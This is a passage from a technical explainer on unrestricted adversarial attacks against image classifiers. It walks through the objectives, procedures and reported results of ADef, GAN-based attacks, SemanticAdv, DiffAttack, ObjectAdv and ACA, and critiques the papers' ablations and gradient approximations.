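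$$\mathcal L_{flow}=\sum_p\sum_{q\in\mathcal N(p)}\sqrt{\big(\Delta u^{(p)}-\Delta u^{(q)}\big)^2+\big(\Delta v^{(p)}-\Delta v^{(q)}\big)^2} .$$

A shift of the entire picture costs nothing under this penalty. A ragged outline on the fox's ear is expensive.

Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, arrived at a similar attack by a different route. ADef approximates the classifier as linear near the current image and calculates the displacement that would just make a wrong label $k$ tie with the right label $l$. With $g$ for the score of $k$ minus the score of $l$, as a function of the displacement field, and $D_0g$ for its gradient at zero displacement, the least-squares solution is

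$$\tau=-\frac{g(0)}{\sum_{s,t}|D_0g(s,t)|^2}\,D_0g .$$

ADef smooths this field with a Gaussian filter, applies it to the image and repeats until the label changes, which took about four rounds on ImageNet. The gradient at each point includes the local slope of the image, so edges move most and flat areas such as clean snow stay in place. An attack counts as successful only if the estimated total displacement is at most 3 pixels everywhere.

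The actual movements were much smaller. Against Inception-v3, the largest displacement in each image averaged 0.6 pixels. The largest change in a pixel's value still averaged about 0.2 of the full range, or about 50 levels out of 255, because a small movement across a sharp edge can replace a dark pixel with a light one.

### Generators before diffusion

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator that turns random numbers into pictures is trained against a discriminator that learns to tell those pictures from real ones. Training continues until the generator's pictures pass as real. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) used a GAN that also accepts a category label, and searched for inputs that produce misclassified pictures.

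Their attack needs no photograph. For a source category $y_s$ and a wrong target $y_t$, it draws a random input $z^0$ and uses gradients to find a nearby $z$ that minimises

$$-\log f(y_t\mid x)+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_i\max(0,\,d_i-\epsilon)-\lambda_2\log c(y_s\mid x),\qquad x=g(z,y_s).$$

Here $g$ is the generator, $x$ the picture it produces, $f$ the classifier under attack, and $c$ a separate classifier trained with the GAN. The input $z$ has $m$ entries, $d_i$ is the distance of entry $i$ from its starting value in $z^0$, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The first term favours pictures that $f$ gives the wrong label, and the last term favours pictures that $c$ gives the right one. There is no original picture to preserve, but the middle term still keeps $z$ near its random starting point, because otherwise the search might return the same picture for a category every time.

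Song and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as any legitimate image that the classifier labels differently from people. This is broader than the definition in SCOOTER, which starts from a correctly classified photograph. Song and colleagues had five crowdworkers label each image and took the majority vote as its true category. This check is needed because, as *AT-GAN* (2019) notes, agreement from the separate classifier cannot guarantee that an image looks realistic to people.

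The experiments covered only handwritten digits, house numbers and faces sorted by gender. Bhattad and colleagues wrote in 2019 that GAN-based attacks usually failed to scale to ImageNet. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) did scale to ImageNet, by training the GAN itself against the target classifier. Once trained, the generator produces an adversarial image in a single pass. The method still generated new pictures rather than altering a given photograph.

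SemanticAdv does alter a given photograph. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, attacked face verification, in which a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. They used StarGAN, a GAN that edits one attribute of a face, such as hair colour or expression, and leaves the rest alone. Given a portrait $x$ with attributes $c$, an attacker picks a new set $c^{new}$, for example with blond hair in place of black. SemanticAdv then mixes the generator's internal features for the two versions and decodes the mixture:

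$$x^*=\mathcal G_{dec}\big(\beta\odot\mathcal G_{enc}(x,c)+(1-\beta)\odot\mathcal G_{enc}(x,c^{new})\big).$$

Each entry of $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the mixture of the original and edited versions for one feature at one location. The attack uses gradients to adjust $\beta$ until the system mistakes the face for that of a chosen other person. The result tends to resemble both versions because each mixed value lies between theirs, and a smoothness penalty discourages abrupt changes in $\beta$ between neighbouring locations. Qiu and colleagues found that this finer control, compared with a single number for the whole picture, was critical to fooling the system while keeping good image quality.

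### Names that refer to the same attack

SAE and SemAdv are two names for Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift. Chen and colleagues (in the ACA paper) and Yuan and colleagues call it SAE, while Fazlija and colleagues call it SemAdv in SCOOTER. SemanticAdv is a different attack, by Qiu and colleagues, that edits faces.

Some papers on colour attacks also use the name SemanticAdv for the colour shift, SAE. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues call it SemAdv in a table and SemanticAdv in their text, and *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) also uses SemanticAdv. A result listed as SemanticAdv in a comparison of colour attacks is therefore probably for SAE. The ColorFool paper also uses its own name, BigAdv, for cAdv.

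### One kind of change, chosen by hand

In the ACA paper, Chen and colleagues object that these attacks modify fixed content, such as colour or texture, that their designers chose subjectively. They single out ColorFool for relying on human intuition about sensitive regions and NCF for relying on the scenes in ADE20K. Yuan and colleagues had already made a similar complaint about NCF's predecessors, criticising ReColorAdv for its small range, cAdv for leaving low-entropy colours unchanged, and ColorFool for its hand-picked list.

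The objection is strongest against the colour attacks. SAE adjusts two numbers, ACE adjusts 64, and the gradient search in NCF adjusts the nine entries of a matrix, while a Stable Diffusion latent for a 512 by 512 picture has 16,384 values. Zhao and colleagues had already made a related point in the PerC-AL paper. They did not use global colour shifts or image filters there because the small search space limits an attack's strength. A few months later, however, they proposed ACE, which is a colour filter.

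The GAN attack of Song and colleagues was less narrow, since it could vary shape and colour together. It lacked a generator good enough for varied photographs, which Stable Diffusion provides, and a way to start from a particular photograph, which inversion provides. However, limiting an attack to one kind of change can help preserve the image's true class. ADef, for example, typically moves edges by less than a pixel, so it has no practical way to turn a red fox into a grey one.

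## How does DiffAttack use a diffusion model's attention maps?

DiffAttack alters a photograph's latent to minimise an objective with three terms, two of which depend on Stable Diffusion's attention maps. Chen and colleagues released the method in May 2023 and later published it in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*. In 2023, Kang and colleagues gave the same name to a different attack, which targets purification defences.

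The journal version keeps the original settings and the original results of the ablations, which switch off one component at a time. It adds LPIPS scores to the main tables, comparisons with the ReColorAdv and cAdv attacks, and a test on aerial photographs.

### From photograph to adversarial image

Chen and colleagues work with pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. The *DiffAttack* code repository (2023) uses Stable Diffusion 2.0, which compresses each picture to a 28 by 28 grid with four numbers per cell, or 3,136 numbers in total. The attack on the photograph of the red fox runs as follows.

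1. Encode the photograph and apply 5 steps of DDIM inversion from a 20-step schedule.
2. Tune the null-text embeddings so that denoising with guidance reproduces the photograph closely.
3. Make two copies of the noisy latent. One stays fixed as a reference, and the attack changes the other.
4. Denoise the changeable copy through the same 5 steps with the prompt "red fox", and record the attention maps at every step.
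5. Decode the result, show it to the surrogate classifier and compute the objective.
6. Follow the gradient back through the decoder and all five denoising steps, and adjust the latent with AdamW, a standard optimiser.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the latent has had 30 updates, then denoise and decode it one last time.

The prompt can be the true category or the surrogate's prediction, so the attacker doesn't need a labelled photograph. The guidance scale is 0 during inversion and 2.5 during denoising. The program *diff latent attack* records the maps by replacing the code inside each attention layer with a version that also passes its softmax weights to a controller.

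Five steps get closer to full noise when the schedule is shorter. In a 20-step schedule, each step covers 50 of the 1,000 time steps, so five reach a quarter of the way. In a 50-step schedule, five would reach only a tenth of the way, leaving the attack less room to change the image, so Chen and colleagues shortened the schedule. They also tried a 10-step schedule, where five steps reach halfway, but the structure of the pictures changed completely.

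A shallow inversion also limits the time and memory needed to compute the gradient. With five inversion steps, one picture took 29.9 seconds and about 14 GB of memory on an RTX 3090 graphics card. Using four steps cut this to around 23 seconds and 12 GB but made the attack somewhat less successful.

DiffAttack sets no explicit limit on how much the latent can change, but its small step size limits the change. AdamW usually moves each value in the latent by no more than about the learning rate per update, so at DiffAttack's rate of 0.01, thirty updates can shift a value by roughly 0.3. Chen and colleagues raised the rate to 0.1 in a variant that aims for a chosen wrong label. Success on the surrogate, VGG-19, rose from 61.4% to 99.8%, but FID rose from 74.7 to 147.2.

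### The three terms

Write $z$ for the latent under attack, $x'(z)$ for the picture it produces, $y$ for the true label and $J$ for the surrogate's error. DiffAttack minimises

$$\mathcal L(z)=10\,\mathcal L_{attack}+10{,}000\,\mathcal L_{transfer}+100\,\mathcal L_{structure},$$

with

$$\mathcal L_{attack}=-J(x'(z),y),\qquad \mathcal L_{transfer}=\mathrm{Var}(\bar A^{cross}),\qquad \mathcal L_{structure}=\|A^{self}-A^{self}_{fix}\|_2^2 .$$

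The first term is an ordinary attack on the surrogate. The minus sign means that lowering the term raises the classifier's error.

In the second term, $\bar A^{cross}$ is the cross-attention map for the category name, averaged over the denoising steps. Its variance is high if the generator links "red fox" to one region of the picture, and zero if it links the name equally to every region.

The third term compares the self-attention maps of the changing latent with those of the fixed copy, again over all the denoising steps. If the attack began to blend the fox's ear into the snow, spots on the ear would start to match spots in the snow, which would change the self-attention map and increase the penalty.

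A latent can satisfy both attention terms at once. The parts of the fox still attend to each other as they did before, but the attention for the words "red fox" is no longer concentrated on them.

### What the variance term rewards

A map with only four cells shows how the cross-attention term works. Suppose the fox fills the top left quarter of the photograph, and the map for its name is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.1\\0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

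The mean is 0.25. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

$$\frac{0.45^2+3\times0.15^2}{4}=0.0675 .$$

If the attack flattens the map to 0.4 for the fox and 0.2 for each of the other cells, the mean stays at 0.25 and the variance falls to 0.0075, a ninth of its earlier value. With 0.25 in every cell it is zero. For a map of $n$ cells with mean $\bar a$, the derivative with respect to one cell is

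$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Var}}{\partial a_i}=\frac{2(a_i-\bar a)}{n},$$

so gradient descent tries to lower the cells above the mean and raise those below it. It can do so only indirectly, by changing the latent from which the generator computes the map.

The term does not measure where attention falls. Moving the peak of 0.7 from the fox to a patch of snow leaves the variance at 0.0675, even though the generator would then have failed to locate the fox. The attack can also reduce the variance without spreading attention more evenly. Cross-attention weights sum to 1 across the prompt's tokens at each location, so the weights for one name have no fixed total across the picture. Halving all four values cuts the variance to about 0.017, but the weight on the fox is still seven times the weight on each patch of snow.

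The weight of 10,000, much larger than the other two, offsets the small size of the variance it multiplies. If a map's cells typically lie 0.01 from the mean, the variance is 0.0001 and the weighted term is 1.

### The generator as a second surrogate

An image that fools two surrogates usually transfers better than one that fools a single surrogate, because it can't depend on quirks of one network. Chen and colleagues treat Stable Diffusion as the second surrogate and call the combination an implicit ensemble. Stable Diffusion learned from captioned pictures to connect words with the regions they describe, and other researchers have used such generators to classify and segment images. If a change to the fox prevents the generator from locating it, the change may have removed evidence that other classifiers also need. The ensemble needs no extra classifier in memory because the attack already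 runs the generator.

DiffAttack's weak point is its assumption that the generator and the classifiers rely on the same evidence. An attack on cross-attention might exploit quirks of the generator's layers, just as a pixel attack exploits quirks of its surrogate. The attention term also acts on intermediate maps, whereas an ordinary surrogate loss acts on the decision. Chen and colleagues name this as a limitation.

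They tested the idea by replacing the cross-attention term with an explicit attack on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. With VGG-19 as the main surrogate, mean accuracy on the ten other classifiers fell from 38.2% to 37.3%, so the explicit version transferred slightly better overall. Results on individual classifiers changed more, with accuracy falling from 52.9% to 46.1% on the transformer ViT-B but rising from 21.1% to 27.2% on the convolutional network ResNet-50. This may be because the version of CLIP in this test is also a transformer.

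Using an ordinary classifier as the second surrogate helped more. When Chen and colleagues added ResNet-50 to VGG-19 and dropped the cross-attention term, mean accuracy on the remaining nine classifiers fell from 40.1% to 27.1%. Adding the transformer Swin-B instead lowered it from 37.8% to 27.6%. Mixer-L, a network with neither convolution nor attention, helped least, lowering it from 38.2% to 34.1%.

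### How much each part adds to transfer

The results below come from Chen and colleagues. Their main ablations use Inception-v3 as the surrogate and measure mean accuracy on ten unseen classifiers. Those classifiers average 90.2% on the unaltered photographs, which have an FID of 57.8.

| Version of the attack | Mean accuracy on unseen classifiers | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pixel attack without a diffusion model | 74.5% | 69.2 | 0.154 |
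| Latent attack, no prompt guidance or cross-attention term | 70.0% | – | – |
| Prompt guidance added | 66.5% | 61.6 | 0.125 |
| Cross-attention term added | 65.4% | 62.3 | 0.126 |

Moving the attack from pixels to the latent accounts for 4.5 points, prompt guidance for 3.5 and the cross-attention term for 1.1. The diffusion model therefore improves transfer mostly through its role in generating the image. The first row uses a basic pixel attack with the same number of iterations as DiffAttack and a limit of 16 levels, so the table doesn't show that latent attacks beat every pixel attack.

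Chen and colleagues think the prompt helps by directing the attack towards the object. Guidance may also help by producing a larger change. When they raised the guidance scale, the images transferred better but looked worse. They chose a scale of 2.5 because going from 1 to 2.5 improved transfer a lot and reduced quality only slightly.

The gain from the cross-attention term is small enough that it could be partly due to chance. With 1,000 photographs, the standard error of a single accuracy near 65% is about 1.5 points, though the average of ten classifiers on the same photographs should vary less. The gain is also uneven, with accuracy falling by 3.6 points on VGG-19 but hardly changing on ViT-B or the two Mixer networks. The attack becomes weaker on the surrogate itself, where accuracy rises from 10.9% to 13.9%.

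The cross-attention term does not improve the attack on four classifiers trained on adversarial examples. Their average accuracy is 68.0% under the pixel attack, 46.9% under the latent attack without the term, and 47.8% with it. Latent changes therefore transfer better than this pixel attack on both groups of classifiers, but the results support the claim about the implicit surrogate on only one group.

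Chen and colleagues also tried a more elaborate use of cross-attention that included the names of rival categories. For the fox, this would mean lowering attention to "red fox", raising it for "kit fox" and other likely answers, and pushing the classifier towards those answers. With five names, accuracy on the surrogate fell from 13.9% to 5.9%, but accuracy on unseen classifiers rose from 65.4% to 69.1%, or to 70.4% with two names. The researchers suspect that aiming at particular wrong labels leaves the attack too few ways to change the picture. The simple variance term doesn't have this problem because it doesn't aim at a particular label.

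### What keeps the picture close to the original

Most of the improvement in image quality comes from using fewer inversion steps. With 10 steps and no other controls, FID is 97.9 and LPIPS is 0.372. Cutting the inversion to 5 steps lowers them to 66.7 and 0.142, adding the self-attention term lowers them to 63.5 and 0.131, and adding the null-text tuning in step 2 lowers them to 62.3 and 0.126. Together, these changes reduce the excess over the untouched photographs' FID from 40.1 points to 4.5, and the shorter inversion accounts for 31.2 points of that drop.

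The self-attention term seems to do less to protect the picture than its place in the method implies. The layout is already mostly fixed when the attack starts, after five inversion steps, so the term has only finer changes to restrain. Chen and colleagues report that it mainly improves texture in their example pictures.

These structural controls limit distortion but weaken the attack. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, removing them lowers mean accuracy on unseen classifiers from 38.2% to 25.5% and raises FID from 63.9 to 96.2.

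### The failed attempt to attack only the object

Some DiffAttack images look badly distorted. Chen and colleagues therefore tried to confine the changes to the object, using the cross-attention map to find it. They divided the map by its largest value and enlarged it to make a mask $M$. The attack then used the picture

$$x'\odot M+x\odot(1-M),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching pixels. A mask value of 1 lets the altered picture through, and a value of 0 keeps the original.

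In the four-cell example, dividing by 0.7 gives 1 for the fox and about 0.14 elsewhere. A soft mask uses these values directly, so about 14% of each change to the snow remains. A hard mask sets everything above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0, which protects the snow completely, but hard masks tended to leave blocky edges.

Masking made the pictures closer to the originals but the attack much less transferable. LPIPS fell from 0.126 to about 0.064, and FID from 62.3 to around 59. Mean accuracy on unseen classifiers rose from 65.4% to 73.3% or 74.2% with a hard mask, depending on the method used to enlarge the map, and to 76.5% with a soft mask, which is about the same as with the plain pixel attack. The masked attack still worked well on the surrogate, the network it was built for, where accuracy rose only from 13.9% to about 18%.

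Chen and colleagues infer that classifiers also use the background. A classifier that has seen many Arctic foxes on snow may treat snow as evidence of an Arctic fox. But the mask also reduces the total change to the image, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. A test could separate them by letting the masked attack change the object more strongly, until its LPIPS matched the unmasked attack's.

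The code repository still offers the mask and a shallower inversion as options for photographs that the attack distorts too much. *AdvDiffuser* (2023) takes the opposite approach, preserving the regions that matter most for recognition and altering the less important ones. The true label is therefore more likely to remain correct, because the object itself changes least.

### ObjectAdv's local attack

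*ObjectAdv* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) returns to attacking only the object. It also finds the object through cross-attention, but it makes a separate hard mask for each word of the category name and combines them. For "red fox", a location counts as part of the object if the mask for either "red" or "fox" includes it.

ObjectAdv applies the mask inside the generator. Outside the object, it replaces the attacked latent with the clean one, and it does the same with both kinds of attention map. For the latent $z^*$ under attack and the clean latent $z$, this means

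$$z^*\leftarrow M\odot z^*+(1-M)\odot z .$$

An additional loss smooths the boundary, where a changed fox might otherwise meet unchanged snow too abruptly.

The method switches prompts during denoising to regain attack strength. The true category guides the early steps, which set the layout and shape, and a prompt suggested by ChatGPT guides the later ones. Zhao, Liang and colleagues describe the second prompt both as a synonym of the true category and as a wrong category. This difference affects whether the original label still fits, because a synonym for "red fox" leaves the animal unchanged, whereas "kit fox" directs the generator to draw another species. In one of their examples, a lorikeet became deformed when the prompt named a cockatoo throughout denoising.

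ObjectAdv's settings may leave no early phase in this schedule. It inverts 5 of 50 steps and attacks from step 45 to step 50, so if denoising starts where inversion stopped, the attack covers every step. A faster version, ObjectAdv-I, attacks only the last step, which leaves four for the true prompt.

ObjectAdv replaces DiffAttack's variance term with one that minimises the correlation between the cross-attention maps of the clean and attacked images. In the four-cell example, flattening the map from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) cuts the variance to a ninth but leaves the correlation with the original map at exactly 1. Moving the peak to another cell leaves the variance unchanged and lowers the correlation to −1/3. ObjectAdv's term therefore rewards moving attention to different places, which DiffAttack's term does not. The mask restores the clean map outside the object, so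 most of that movement has to happen inside the object.

Zhao, Liang and colleagues compared the attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Their published averages include the surrogate, but the averages below cover only the five unseen classifiers. They are given first for all images and then with a quality filter that in effect counts rejected images as failures.

| Attack | ASR, all images | ASR, PSNR above 22 | ASR, FID below 45 |
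|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DiffAttack | 62.0% | 33.2% | 25.5% |
| DiffAttack with mask | 36.7% | 28.7% | 20.3% |
| ObjectAdv | 45.3% | 40.8% | 45.3% |
| ObjectAdv-I | 50.5% | 44.9% | 50.5% |
| ACA | 58.7% | 6.7% | 43.8% |

Without a filter, ObjectAdv recovers about a third of the transfer success that DiffAttack lost through masking, and ObjectAdv-I recovers just over half. The reported success rates appear to include images that the classifiers already got wrong, because DiffAttack's rates almost exactly equal 100% minus the accuracies in its paper. An attack that did nothing would therefore score about 8% on the same five classifiers.

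ObjectAdv ranks first only after a filter removes low-quality images. The filter keeps images with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) above 22. PSNR measures pixel distance on a logarithmic scale, and a value above 22 means a root-mean-square change below about 20 levels out of 255. The filter therefore reintroduces the kind of limit that unrestricted attacks are designed to avoid. It favours methods that leave the background unchanged, and it rejects a natural-looking picture if the snow has changed colour enough. ACA's success rate is 6.7% under this filter and 43.8% under the one based on FID, which is also a flawed filter because it scores sets of images rather than single images.

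Zhao, Liang and colleagues list an FID of 26.8 for ObjectAdv and 62.6 for DiffAttack, but the two scores probably use different reference images. The DiffAttack score is identical to the one in DiffAttack's own paper, where even the untouched photographs score far above 26.8. LPIPS avoids this problem. It is 0.053 for ObjectAdv and 0.137 for DiffAttack, so ObjectAdv, the local attack, stays closer to the photograph.

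ObjectAdv also had a higher average success rate against three defences (53.8% versus 41.7% for DiffAttack). It took 15.2 seconds per image, compared with 29.9 for DiffAttack. ObjectAdv-I took 4.5 seconds.

ObjectAdv's ablations measure success only on the surrogate, so it is harder to tell how the method regains transfer. With the mask and edge smoothing already applied, switching prompts raises surrogate success from 93.8% to 99.2%. Using DiffAttack's mask instead lowers it to 90.3%, and using a random mask lowers it to 84.6%. The new prompt and better mask may also help on unseen classifiers, but when DiffAttack tried rival category names, surrogate results improved and transfer got worse.

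## How does ACA search for adversarial images?

ACA and DiffAttack both search for a misleading latent, but at different depths. DiffAttack inverts the photograph a quarter of the way and changes a latent that still holds much of the fox. ACA inverts it all the way to $z_T$, which looks like noise, and moves each value there by at most 0.1. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues presented ACA at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. (DiffAttack is the work of another group, Jianqi Chen and colleagues.)

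### The surface of natural images

ACA assumes that a generator can represent the low-dimensional surface on which natural images lie. Chen and colleagues require the generator to have enough capacity to produce realistic images and a latent space that aligns with image content. They chose Stable Diffusion as a compromise between image quality and the amount of computation needed.

With the caption and the null-text embeddings fixed, each noise latent produces one image. A latent has 16,384 values, so the images ACA can produce form a surface of at most 16,384 dimensions, 1/48 the number in pixel space.

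ACA searches a different surface for each photograph, so the surface is less universal than the premise suggests. To rebuild a photograph, ACA also stores 50 null-text embeddings tuned to it, one for each denoising step. Each embedding has $77\times768=59{,}136$ numbers, making almost 3 million in total, more than the photograph has colour values. The tuned embeddings weren't part of the generator's training, so that training doesn't guarantee that every nearby point is a plausible picture.

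Chen and colleagues also use the surface to explain why adversarial images transfer between classifiers. They argue that classifiers fit the same surface because they learn from natural photographs, so an image on it that fools one classifier should fool others, regardless of architecture. Their second reason is that Stable Diffusion, like transformer classifiers, contains self-attention layers.

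ACA's results fit this account. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled each of nine unseen classifiers on between 52% and 69% of the images. But success rates alone can't confirm the account, because we would also expect them to be fairly even across architectures if the search sometimes changed the object itself. Any good classifier will change its answer if the red fox has become a grey fox.

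### From the photograph to the altered latent

For the fox photograph, the procedure is as follows.

1. Ask the captioning model BLIP-2 to describe the picture. The request in the code is "Please give a detailed description of the image." Convert the answer to the prompt embedding $C$.
2. Encode the photograph and run DDIM inversion through all 50 steps with a guidance scale of 1, storing the latent at each step.
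3. Raise the guidance scale to 7.5 and tune a null-text embedding for each step, with up to ten updates per step. The maximum of 500 updates equals the full budget in Mokady and colleagues' experiments.
4. Add a change $\delta$, which starts at zero, to the noise latent. Denoise through all 50 steps, decode the result, and shrink it from 512 to 224 pixels a side for the surrogate classifier.
5. Compute the objective and an approximate gradient for the latent.
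6. Update $\delta$ and clip every value to the range from −0.1 to 0.1.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the latent has had ten updates, then generate the final picture.

The first three steps don't involve a classifier, so an attacker can run them once and reuse the results with several surrogates. The whole procedure takes about two minutes per picture.

Write $x'(\delta)$ for the picture that the altered latent produces. ACA looks for

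$$\max_{\delta}\;J(f(x'(\delta)),y)-0.1\,\mathcal L_{mse}(x'(\delta),x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le0.1 .$$

The first term rewards misclassification and the second penalises squared distance from the photograph. With $g_k$ for the gradient at update $k$, the rule is

$$m_k=m_{k-1}+\frac{g_k}{\|g_k\|_1},\qquad \delta_k=\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_{k-1}+0.04\,\mathrm{sign}(m_k),\,-0.1,\,0.1\big).$$

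The running total $m_k$ is the momentum. Its decay factor in ACA is 1, so earlier gradients keep their full weight. Each update moves a value by 0.04, so three updates in one direction take it to the limit, and five take it from one limit to the other.

A limit of 0.1 is small compared with the noise. A latent of 16,384 standard Gaussian values has a length of about $\sqrt{16{,}384}=128$. If every entry of $\delta$ is at the limit, $\delta$ has a length of 12.8. Adding it at right angles to the latent increases the length only to 128.6, so the altered latent is still about as long as ordinary noise. But ACA searches for a specific pattern of $\delta$, and a small structured change can alter the picture much more than a random one of the same size.

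The paper's algorithm returns the image from the last update. The code that Chen and colleagues released runs all ten rounds but returns the most recent latent that fooled the surrogate. It uses the tenth update only if none of the earlier latents fooled it.

The other difference is that the code's penalty uses the Euclidean distance between the two pictures instead of the mean squared error, so it doesn't square the distance or divide by the number of values. The classifier's input has 150,528 values. If the root-mean-square difference between the pictures is 0.5 in the classifier's normalised units, or roughly 29 colour levels out of 255, the mean squared error is 0.25, which takes 0.025 off the objective after weighting. The code's distance is $0.5\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx194$, which takes off 19.4. The penalty's gradient, which steers the search, is about 390 times larger in the code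 here.

So the code pulls the picture back towards the photograph much harder than the published formula would. Even so, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that the penalty does little to preserve what a picture shows, perhaps because it constrains pixel values rather than high-level content. They leave it out of SCA, their later attack that builds on ACA.

### Deriving the skip gradient

Step 5 needs to know how the finished latent $z_0$ responds to a change in $z_T$. Because the exact calculation overflowed memory, Chen and colleagues start from the noising formula for the last time step,

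$$z_T=\sqrt{\alpha_T}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_T}\,\epsilon ,$$

and solve it for the clean latent:

$$z_0=\frac{z_T}{\sqrt{\alpha_T}}-s_T\,\epsilon .$$

Here $s_T$ is the ratio of noise to signal at that step. If the noise $\epsilon$ stays fixed while $z_T$ changes, the second term drops out of the derivative:

$$\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_T}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_T}}\approx14.58 .$$

*Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (2023) lists $\sqrt{\alpha_T}$ for Stable Diffusion as 0.068265. Its reciprocal is 14.65, so the constant is about right. ACA multiplies the constant by the gradient at $z_0$, which takes little compute because it requires backpropagating only through the classifier and the decoder.

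The skip gradient simplifies only the backward calculation. ACA still fully denoises the altered latent before each update, so it computes every new gradient from the image the latent actually produces. Each update can therefore partly correct errors in the previous one.

*Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023), which appeared in the same month as ACA, also replaces the derivative of the denoising process with a constant and mentions several earlier works that did so. The approximation halved the attack's running time and cut its graphics memory use by 75%, while the success rate stayed high.

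The alternative is to compute exact gradients with less memory. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this by making each denoising step reversible. The paper lists ACA among the attacks that send gradients back through many denoising steps, but ACA's code runs those steps with gradient recording switched off.

### What the derivation assumes

In the noising formula, $\epsilon$ is drawn at random, independently of the latent. During denoising, however, the network predicts the noise from the latent, so changing $z_T$ also changes the prediction. The inconsistency is easiest to see in *AdvLogo* (2024), an attack on object detectors. *AdvLogo* explicitly writes the predicted noise as a function of the latent, but then uses the same constant derivative, which ignores that dependence.

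The missing part can be written out exactly. Let $s_t=\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t}$ again be the ratio of noise to signal, and let $\tilde\epsilon_t$ be the guided noise prediction at step $t$. Adding up all the DDIM steps gives

$$z_0=\frac{z_T}{\sqrt{\alpha_T}}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}(s_t-s_{t-1})\,\tilde\epsilon_t ,$$

and the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_T}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_T}}\,I-\sum_{t=1}^{T}(s_t-s_{t-1})\,\frac{\partial\tilde\epsilon_t}{\partial z_T}.$$

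Here $I$ is the identity matrix, so each value of $z_T$ affects only the matching value of $z_0$. ACA keeps this first term and drops the sum.

The sum that ACA drops is not small. In a simplified case where the values in clean latents are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the noisy latent also has variance 1 at every step, and the best possible noise prediction is $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,z_t$. With that prediction, denoising in many small steps ends at the latent it started from, so the true derivative is 1. The term that ACA keeps is 14.58, and the dropped sum would cancel 13.58 of it.

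### Why the constant has no effect

In this simplified case, the skip gradient is more than 14 times too large, but ACA would still make the right updates. The update rule divides each gradient by its total size and then uses only signs, so scaling a gradient by a positive constant doesn't change the update.

For example, if a latent has only two values and the gradient at $z_0$ is $(0.6,\,-0.2)$, the absolute values of the gradient sum to 0.8, so the normalised gradient is $(0.75,\,-0.25)$. Multiplying the gradient by 14.58 before normalising gives $(8.748,\,-2.916)$, whose absolute values sum to 11.664, so the normalised gradient is the same. Either way, the first value of the latent rises by 0.04 and the second falls by 0.04.

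Momentum doesn't change this. If the next gradient is $(-0.1,\,-0.3)$, it normalises to $(-0.25,\,-0.75)$ with or without the constant, and the running total becomes $(0.5,\,-1)$. This moves $\delta$ to $(0.08,\,-0.08)$. Its first value rises again, although the latest gradient alone would have lowered it.

ACA's code does not contain the constant 14.58. It uses the gradient at $z_0$ directly as the gradient for $z_T$. The constant is finite only because Stable Diffusion's noising leaves a trace of the image at the last step. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* treats that trace as a defect and proposes a schedule that ends in pure noise. With such a schedule, $\alpha_T$ would be zero and the constant infinite, but ACA's update rule would not need to change.

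What ACA does rely on is the identity matrix. In real latents neighbouring values are related, since a patch of snow is mostly smooth, and changing one value of $z_T$ can change several values of $z_0$. Suppose the true derivative in the two-value example is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The correct gradient for $z_T$ is then

$$(0.6-0.1,\;0.3-0.2)=(0.5,\,0.1),$$

so both values should rise. ACA lowers the second one. To a first approximation its update still raises the objective, by $0.04\times(0.5-0.1)=0.016$, compared with 0.024 for the correct signs. If the off-diagonal entries were 2 instead of 0.5, the correct gradient would be $(0.2,\,1.0)$ and the same update would lower the objective.

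### How well the approximation works

The approximation is good enough for ACA to fool the surrogate on 88% to 93% of the images, depending on which of four surrogates it used. It is less clear how much a better gradient would increase transfer success.

Pan and colleagues call the skip gradient "overly simplistic" in the SCA paper and report that it introduces significant errors. Using ViT-B as the surrogate, they tested their own attack with the skip gradient and with a gradient estimated by trying random changes to the latent. The attack fooled ViT-B on 59.6% of the images with the skip gradient and 89.0% with the estimate. Its average success rate on four unseen classifiers was 23.5% with the skip gradient and 56.7% with the estimate.

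These results probably exaggerate the problem for ACA, which had a success rate of 87.7% on ViT-B. SCA uses a different sampler with only 10 to 20 steps, and Pan and colleagues expect the error to be larger with fewer steps.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ACA, made a comparison closer to ACA in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*. Their attack, APA, has one version with the skip gradient and one with gradient checkpointing, which computes the full gradient but saves memory by recalculating intermediate results. The two versions fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, almost equally often (99.6% and 99.7%). On unseen classifiers, the average success rate was 75.3% with the skip gradient and 88.0% with the full gradient.

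The full gradient may explain only part of that gap, because the full-gradient version uses 10 denoising steps and the skip-gradient version uses 50. Jiang and colleagues found that the full-gradient version became less effective with more than 10 steps, which they attribute to overly long gradient chains. Replacing ACA's skip gradient with an exact one over all 50 steps might therefore help less than the comparison suggests.

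### Keeping the colours in range

Moving the latent can push decoded colour values outside the range from 0 to 1, which an image file cannot store. Ordinary clipping would fix this, but its gradient is zero outside the range, so the search gets no signal from those pixels. Chen and colleagues use a function with a small slope there instead. As printed in the paper, it is

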